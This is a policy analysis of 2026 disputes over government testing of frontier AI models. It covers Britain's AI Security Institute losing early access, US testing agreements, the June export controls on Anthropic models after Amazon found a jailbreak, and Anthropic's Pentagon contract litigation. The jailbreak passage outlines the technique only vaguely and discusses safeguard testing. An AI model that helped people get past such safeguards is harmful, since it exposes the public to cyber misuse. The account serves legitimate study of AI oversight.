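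### September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and that the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones, "as quickly as possible". AISI was not among the recipients. Because the model never went on general sale, the institute could not test it after the launch as it could an ordinary commercial model.

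The public learned of the exclusion about a week later, from the Financial Times. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Anthropic gave no reason. Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of the Financial Times story, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, adds that some officials in London suspected a request from Washington, though nobody had confirmed this. It also says that the month before, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government's work, had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean.

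Ministers avoided a public quarrel. In the Commons on 9 September, an opposition leader asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, about the report. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security and could also help with solutions. The Cabinet Office said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's "most powerful model GPT-6 Astra before public release" the week before.

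Relations between AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, were already strained when de Zoete wrote to Byrne that month. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, had complained on 7 September that the institute took almost two months to answer a request for a meeting. In his letter, de Zoete acknowledged that AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1 and wrote that, as Anthropic had made clear, no organisation outside the United States had it. He also confirmed the test of Astra. Mint quotes his explanation that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models "that represent industry-wide capability jumps". If AISI selects models in that way, missing one release need not mean a wider loss of access. But Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity, two fields in which a government has most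 reason to want its own tests.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited two anonymous sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Both companies declined to comment, the White House did not respond to Politico or Bloomberg, and no company or government has confirmed the report on the record.

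The senior American official said the reason was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before foreign partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Taken at face value, the policy set an order of testing and did not exclude Britain. That could explain how AISI tested Astra before release, if US testers had seen it first. The policy also fits a precedent from June, when the same office and another part of the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). But for a pre-release tester, going second can amount to exclusion. ITPro links the request to models that the two companies launched on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. If the American review lasted until launch day, AISI had no time left for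 tests that could influence the release.

It is less certain whether the request caused the Mythos 5.1 exclusion. Politico said that Anthropic "appears" to have complied, and Anthropic's own mention of coordination with the US government also suggests this. Neither establishes that Washington asked for this model to be withheld before 1 September. Anthropic could also have limited the launch on its own initiative, to avoid trouble with an administration that had forced two of its models offline in June. The result for Britain was the same, but the remedies differ, because diplomacy with Washington can reverse a request but the company may remain cautious even after that.

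### October and after

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Narayan, by then the minister for AI with a seat at the cabinet table, spoke in London the next day. He said that Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. "Retain" suggests that Britain had never lost access, and The Indian Express observes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss. The press described a reversal, and LBC's headline, *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety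 tests*, went further by implying that the earlier request had been a ban. British ministers had a reason to prefer "retain", because it let them welcome the result without accusing an ally of withdrawing anything.

Narayan also confirmed that AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". This statement by a named minister is the firmest public evidence of access after the interruption. It is weak evidence about the reversal, however, because Argon is a Google model and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had also given the most explicit promise of the three. Narayan did not list the other models being tested, and "now conducting" does not establish whether AISI had Argon before Google announced it.

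### A promise that a third party could block

In September, the developers' home government could prevent them from giving Britain the access they had promised, which made Britain's difficulty different from an ordinary withdrawal. That government had not promised Britain access itself. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, a technology agreement, the two countries undertook to advance the partnership between AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, exchange staff and improve their understanding of the most advanced models. Such cooperation is compatible with an American rule that CAISI goes first. CAISI had its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, updated by May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

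Under Telser's rule, a developer caught between the two governments had a clear reason to stop giving Britain access, because stopping protected its far more valuable relationship with the United States. Britain could respond to a withdrawal with criticism and less cooperation. The United States had shown in June that it could cut a company off from every foreign customer, when it ordered one to "suspend all access" by foreign nationals, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts.

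A binding contract would have helped Britain somewhat. If a new law or order forbids performance, the developer often has a defence, depending on the contract's terms and governing law, but a government request is a much weaker excuse. Under such a contract, Anthropic or OpenAI could have told the White House that it needed a formal order before it could break it, and an order has a stated legal basis that a court can examine. Without an order, the American rules were hard to challenge because the administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

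### Which remedy worked

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that Britain needed a law. An institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth", he wrote, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A statute could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would stop a developer from skipping AISI before a British launch, but Mythos 5.1 had no British launch. To cover that model, Parliament would have had to make a company's other British sales depend on giving AISI access, and a company under American orders to withhold access might then have left the market. The European Union's experience also gives some reason to doubt that a law would secure access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 only on 10 September, after months of talks, and did not have Mythos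 5.1. However, ENISA does not enforce the EU's AI law, so its wait is an imperfect test of what legal powers can achieve.

Diplomacy is the best-supported explanation for the reversal, though the evidence is thin. The Telegraph attributed the change to lobbying by Narayan, who credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Both accounts come from the British side, and a minister has an interest in claiming a success. The American government has not publicly explained the change. It may have had its own reasons, since it was becoming more active on AI safety generally. Its new AI task force had said two days before the Telegraph's story that developers must report security incidents. Some British politicians also pressed Burnham for stricter rules on American developers, but no report connects that pressure with the reversal.

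AISI's expertise probably gave the diplomats a better case. The Star puts the institute's government backing at £360 million, against about $10 million this year for CAISI, though the British figure may cover several years. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. American officials who shut AISI out would lose competent help with a problem that also worried them. But AISI was just as expert on 1 September, when Anthropic left it out, so expertise alone did not secure access. AISI must also renew that expertise with each generation of models. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects Washington to guard its lead more closely and calls any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

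When Bloomberg pressed Narayan on how long the restored access would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He also said he was "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest models. The reports describe no new written commitment from Washington, so the administration could repeat its request before the next launch, and Britain would have the same remedies as before.

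Britain was already trying to reduce that dependence before the dispute. By June it was investing £1.6 billion in British AI companies and hardware, which may eventually strengthen its bargaining position but does not yet give AISI a British frontier model to test. It was also seeking allies, and in April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). On 30 November Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries and called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Such an agreement would help with the September problem only if the United States joined it, because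 the other countries also depend on American models.

In a written answer on 3 December, published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a Foreign Office minister said that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". He did not name any models. The MP's question referred to Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The pause delays the clearest test of whether the company will again give AISI access before a launch.

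## US testing agreements and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

The US government, whose reported request interrupted Britain's testing, also relies on voluntary agreements for early access to models. Its testers at the Commerce Department have worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. In June 2026 the same department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take two models offline, even though the company had cooperated with the testers.

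### The agreements since August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements set up a framework for the institute to receive each company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. In return, the institute "plans to provide feedback" on possible safety improvements. The announcement mentions no contract, licence or lighter regulation.

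The feedback had some value. In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that both companies had described specific security improvements that came from the American testers' work with Britain's AISI. But the government's plan to provide feedback doesn't oblige it to keep doing so.

By then the Trump administration had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the new agreements build on the earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The change of government had thus led to new terms for promises made under the previous administration. The companies presumably consented, but a voluntary memorandum would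 have given them little basis to insist on the old terms.

Under the May agreements, the developers give CAISI models before release, and CAISI can keep evaluating them afterwards. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) adds that testing takes place in classified environments and that CAISI studies versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Those versions show what a model could do for someone who got past its protections, and they are among the most sensitive things a developer can share.

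NIST described all these agreements in press announcements, but the texts do not appear to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot know how long before a release the developer must provide a model, whether every major model qualifies, or how much notice either side must give before stopping. They also cannot know whether CAISI may pass its results to other agencies, or whether those agencies may use them against the developer. The 2024 memoranda were voluntary. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted them with a Californian bill, then awaiting the governor's decision, that would have penalised violations. Britain's memoranda are public, although they promise little.

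### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days, until about 1 August, to design a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The framework is for "AI developers" in general, and the order neither names nor excludes any company.

The review would begin with classified tests of a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide whether the model was a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government could choose together. That release may come well before a public launch.

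The order contains few commitments about how the government will use what it learns. Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, which the agencies still had to write. The order does not prevent an agency from restricting a model because of what a voluntary test revealed. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Semafor reported that the administration declined to publish its AI security framework, so the public may not know of any limits on use that it contains.

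Section 3(c) comes closer to a promise, but it limits only the powers that section 3 creates. It provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The White House had also said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*), so a developer might have concluded that it would not need permission to release a model. Section 5, however, preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws, and adds that the order gives nobody a right enforceable against the United States. The Commerce Department used one of those existing powers ten days later.

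### From Amazon's discovery to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) in the newly released Fable 5, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw on a call with White House officials that he had scheduled for another purpose. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried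 about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models.

At 1 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the government called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. Anthropic did neither before the deadline. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. customers had lost access.

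Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination or transferring it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). It did not order a shutdown. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if the technology never leaves the United States, so the requirement covered foreign customers in America and Anthropic's foreign employees.

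The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It could not tell which customers it was still allowed to serve, so it cut off everyone. With more notice, it might have been able to keep serving verified Americans.

### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence without first making a rule for the whole industry. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which concerns the risk that foreign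 military intelligence services will use an American product.

Four members of Congress from both parties questioned the decision on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the office of Representative Liccardo. They asked whether the department had followed the Act's interagency and public-notice process for identifying an emerging technology, what evidence there was of a military intelligence risk, and whether similar models from other companies remained unrestricted. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

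Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". In his view, Congress and the department did not design these powers for publicly accessible AI systems, especially those that customers reach only through the developer's servers. The controls might also conflict with constitutional protection of speech, because courts have treated published computer code as speech.

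These objections are serious, but they were of little immediate use to Anthropic. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from much of the usual judicial review of government agencies, and a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than a negotiation. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the department lifted the controls within three weeks.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

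Administration officials said the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix it and that the administration then acted reluctantly (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Senior officials called the controls a last resort after hours of requests. Sacks also denied that the order was related to Anthropic's earlier contract dispute with the Pentagon (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, 2026).

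The government also had wider concerns. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Some weeks earlier, the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to receive its earlier Mythos model. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. The officials suspected one, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Other press accounts identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. A source close to Anthropic said that it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

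Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It added that the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and others had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to all companies would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

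Anthropic's more detailed post of 30 June acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had left out. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. Several less capable models could also find the flaws described in Amazon's report.

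That comparison is Anthropic's strongest argument. If an attacker can get the same help from an unrestricted model, removing Fable 5 achieves little. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they concern only the jailbreak that Amazon found. Anthropic also said that the model underneath Fable 5 was better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws. Officials could reasonably worry that someone would find a more serious jailbreak, even if this one was harmless. But that worry applied equally when Anthropic launched the model on 9 June, and it does not explain a 90-minute deadline.

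Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

### Not a misuse of testing access

A developer that shares an unreleased model risks giving the government evidence to use against it, but the available accounts do not suggest that this happened in June. Amazon found the jailbreak in a product already on the market, and Amazon's chief executive reported it to the government. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* adds that other technology executives also raised concerns about Fable. None of the accounts traces the June order to a CAISI evaluation, so a stricter confidentiality clause in Anthropic's agreement with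 CAISI would not have prevented the order.

Earlier testing gave Anthropic evidence for its defence, but it was not approval. According to Herrera and Nolan's source, the government had never indicated that it considered the export of Fable a security threat. No published commitment treats a completed test as clearance to release, though a developer might understandably do so.

Information that Anthropic shared outside the tests probably hurt the company. The Washington Post reported, according to Herrera and Nolan, that the longer list of Mythos recipients damaged officials' trust in Anthropic. Officials learned of the additions because Anthropic told them. If developers conclude that candour invites restrictions, they may tell the government less. However, concealing the additions could have caused a worse dispute later.

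### The price of lifting the controls

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but talks two days later ended without agreement. On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day.

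In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement inconveniences Anthropic's customers.

Anthropic also made new promises. It would give "designated government partners" expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its staff would work alongside the government's evaluators. The company would also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share its reports on hostile activity before publishing them, and supply computing power for government testing and research.

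*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports, based on Reuters' reading of Lutnick's letter, that the department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to address security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

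That warning backs Anthropic's promises with a sanction that most access commitments lack, but only the government can use it. The reports mention no comparable penalty if the government leaks a model, delays a review or restricts a release without good reason. In Han and colleagues' model, players agree in advance to a penalty for breaking their word, whereas Anthropic made its commitments after the government had already shown what the penalty would be.

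The settlement also has features of hold-up. Anthropic had launched a model that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people, and it was preparing to list its shares, so each day offline was expensive. Only the government could let the model back online, and it obtained promises about future models that went well beyond one jailbreak. But Anthropic may have been willing to make much the same commitments anyway, since it had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and had spent ten weeks helping to develop the approach in the June executive order.

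### A power the government had kept

The public documents contain no government promise not to restrict Anthropic's releases, and the executive order expressly preserved existing powers. The terms of Anthropic's agreement with CAISI are unknown, but if they had ruled out such restrictions, the company would have had good reason to mention it. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic complained that the process was unfair but did not allege a broken promise. The administration had approved 111 recipients of the earlier Mythos model, but this did not commit it to permitting later models or keeping the approval in place. Even with a binding contract, Anthropic might not have won damages, because the sovereign acts doctrine can protect the government when its own public measures prevent it from performing.

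The best reading is that the government used a power it had never given up. This does not settle whether it did so lawfully, and Bullock's objections do not depend on any promise to Anthropic.

Anthropic offered more access instead of withholding its voluntary cooperation, because the licence requirement was harming it far more than cooperation would. It also repeated its call for legislation. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law could give a developer notice, reasons and a chance to appeal, none of which a voluntary testing agreement guarantees.

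### OpenAI's restricted release

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's first concession to Anthropic, but it did so at the government's request rather than under an order. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026).

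Accounts differ on how much control the government had over choosing customers. OpenAI says only that it "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Quartz describes a list that the government curated and concludes that the restriction went beyond the voluntary framework. That conclusion is partly right. The executive order provides for developers and officials to choose early partners together, so a joint list fits it, but it does not provide for the government to ask a developer to hold back general release after the review ends. The agencies' deadline for finishing the framework had also not yet passed, so OpenAI was cooperating with a procedure whose rules were still unwritten.

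OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent, arguing that this kind of process keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It accepted the restriction as the quickest route to a wider release "in the coming weeks", while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. According to Sobhan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite "optimal".

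OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose two models within hours of rejecting a government demand. Its compliance is therefore weak evidence that developers would accept such restrictions without the threat of controls.

### CAISI's uncertain position

In May, NIST had described CAISI as the industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. According to Axios, Chris Fall had recently become CAISI's director after the administration reportedly pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, four days into the job.

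The June executive order did not name CAISI. It gave the main design work to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, and provided for consultation with the Commerce Department through NIST's director. The NSA director had the power to decide which models were covered. On paper, these arrangements moved an important part of testing away from CAISI, but the order did not end CAISI's agreements with developers.

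CAISI reportedly worked on GPT-5.6 Sol and on Fable 5's safeguards, which suggests that the administration had not shut it out of testing by the end of June. It is still unclear whether officials restricted CAISI's public reports. If testing moves to classified NSA assessments, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a developer has kept its access commitments or whether the government has used the results fairly.

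## Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

The Defense Department had a written agreement with Anthropic, but dropped the company as a supplier before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Anthropic sued the government when the relationship broke down. One federal court ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, and another ruled for the government in September.

### The agreement and its limits

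American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a defence software company. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to integrate AI across the department's work, according to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

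Anthropic built models for the government and went through 18 months of vetting to obtain a Top Secret facility clearance. These investments exposed it to hold-up, because a clearance is worth much less to a company that has lost its main security customer.

The department had to follow Anthropic's usage policy for military customers. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. The later ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes this policy as a purely contractual limit. Once Anthropic had delivered a model to the department or a prime contractor, it could not see the military's prompts, alter the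 model or switch it off, so it might never have found out if an officer had used Claude for a prohibited purpose.

### From "all lawful uses" to two designations

In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to an Anthropic court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The two sides were discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

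Two events in January 2026 made a compromise harder. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted a general policy. Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons. By February both sides were arguing their case in the press.

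Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

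The two threats rest on conflicting premises. One is that Anthropic endangers military systems and should be removed from them, and the other is that the military must have its product. The threats still work well together as bargaining tactics, because either one would leave Anthropic worse off than signing.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic", and that Anthropic would keep serving the department for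 up to six months.

On 4 March Anthropic received two formal letters signed by Hegseth, one under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and one under section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

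### The argument over a supplier's veto

The department's best argument is about reliability, and it holds even if Anthropic acted in good faith throughout. A commander who builds a defence system around a model has to know that it will work when needed. Congress and the president decide which military actions are lawful, and voters can remove them but not a supplier. If every supplier adds its own prohibitions, officers must check each new use against that supplier's terms, and the two sides may disagree during an operation about what those terms mean.

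Michael gave two examples. He said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. He also said that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and nobody claims that Anthropic tried to stop it. Still, an officer planning an operation would not want to wait for such an assurance.

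The department also cannot easily inspect a model for hidden refusals. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the government's lawyers argued that undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's private morality could endanger troops and civilians. Ending the department's own agreement with Anthropic would not have removed this risk, because other contractors could still build Claude into what they sold to the military. Thayer (2026), writing from outside government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" creates operational uncertainty.

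Anthropic's best argument is also about reliability. It had trained and tested Claude, and it did not believe the model could conduct lethal autonomous warfare safely. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of monitoring that existing law "was not written to address". If he is right, a promise to stay within the law protects Americans less than it appears to. Anthropic also said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which a company that wanted a veto would have had little reason to do.

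Both arguments can be sound. A military has good reason not to buy a system on Anthropic's terms, and a developer has good reason not to sell its system for uses it considers unsafe. Normally the two would stop doing business, but the department went further. Its argument can justify barring Claude from contractors' work on weapons, but not from a contractor's customer-service chatbot, which Hegseth's announcement also covered.

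### Which side withdrew

On the public record, the government withdrew. Anthropic had promised access with two exceptions, and the department had worked under both since March 2025. The department then decided it would no longer accept them, and Anthropic refused to make a broader promise. Anthropic was still offering access on the same terms when the president told agencies to stop using Claude.

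The department could reply that GenAI.mil was a new deployment and that it had no duty to accept the old terms for new business. That is a fair defence of its negotiating position, but the president's directive also covered existing uses. A better reply would be that Anthropic had begun to interpret its restrictions more broadly, which would have been a partial withdrawal by the company. The executive's question about the military operation is weak evidence of this, but Anthropic took no action after it.

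Even so, the withdrawal may not have been a breach. Everyone in the California case, including Anthropic, agreed that the department could stop using Claude and look for another vendor. The department's right to terminate for convenience would probably also have covered the July 2025 agreement.

Both sides also had reason to complain of hold-up. After Anthropic had paid for its clearance and its government models, the department demanded better terms and backed the demand with threats to the company's other business. The department also depended on Anthropic, since it gave itself six months to replace Claude, and in that time a supplier could in principle ask for a say in military decisions. Hegseth expressed that fear when he wrote that troops would never be "held hostage" by technology companies. It is hard to know how seriously he took it, because three days earlier he had told Anthropic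 that he had many other vendors.

### The California ruling of 27 August

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures in March and ruled on the merits in August. She decided the case without a trial, on facts neither side disputed. Her ruling covers the president's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252, but not the one under section 4713.

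The central claim was retaliation for speech. To prove it under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

Lin found that Amodei's public statements were protected, even though they arose from a contract negotiation, because limits on military AI are a matter of public concern. The government did not dispute that its actions had a deterrent effect on speech. Its own officials had supplied most of the evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Michael had argued in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the section 3252 designation, that the risk grew when Anthropic began "engaging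 in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government answered that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term was reason enough to act, and that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet. Lin rejected this because the department had accepted the restrictions and praised Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She also noted that the government's lawyers said the department feared secret tampering regardless of its contractual rights, and concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the government's action by signing. That inference is the weakest part of her reasoning, because Hegseth's ultimatum had offered Anthropic that choice.

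Courts normally allow the government more latitude with its own employees and contractors. Under the *Pickering* test, they weigh the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that the test did not apply because barring a company from all federal work and telling private firms to shun it goes well beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won under *Pickering* too, because the measures went far beyond what any risk of the company tampering with a model would justify.

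Lin's due process ruling concerned the procedure the government followed. The Fifth Amendment usually entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away a protected interest. Damage to a company's reputation qualifies only when it comes with the loss of a legal right, and here Anthropic lost the right to compete for federal contracts. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only through the lawsuit. Earlier notice might have mattered a great deal, because Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during combat, a claim that Anthropic could have corrected at once and that the government later abandoned. The government argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterwards. Lin accepted that an emergency can justify acting before hearing from the company, but she found no emergency, since the department tested each Claude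 model and controlled when to deploy a new one.

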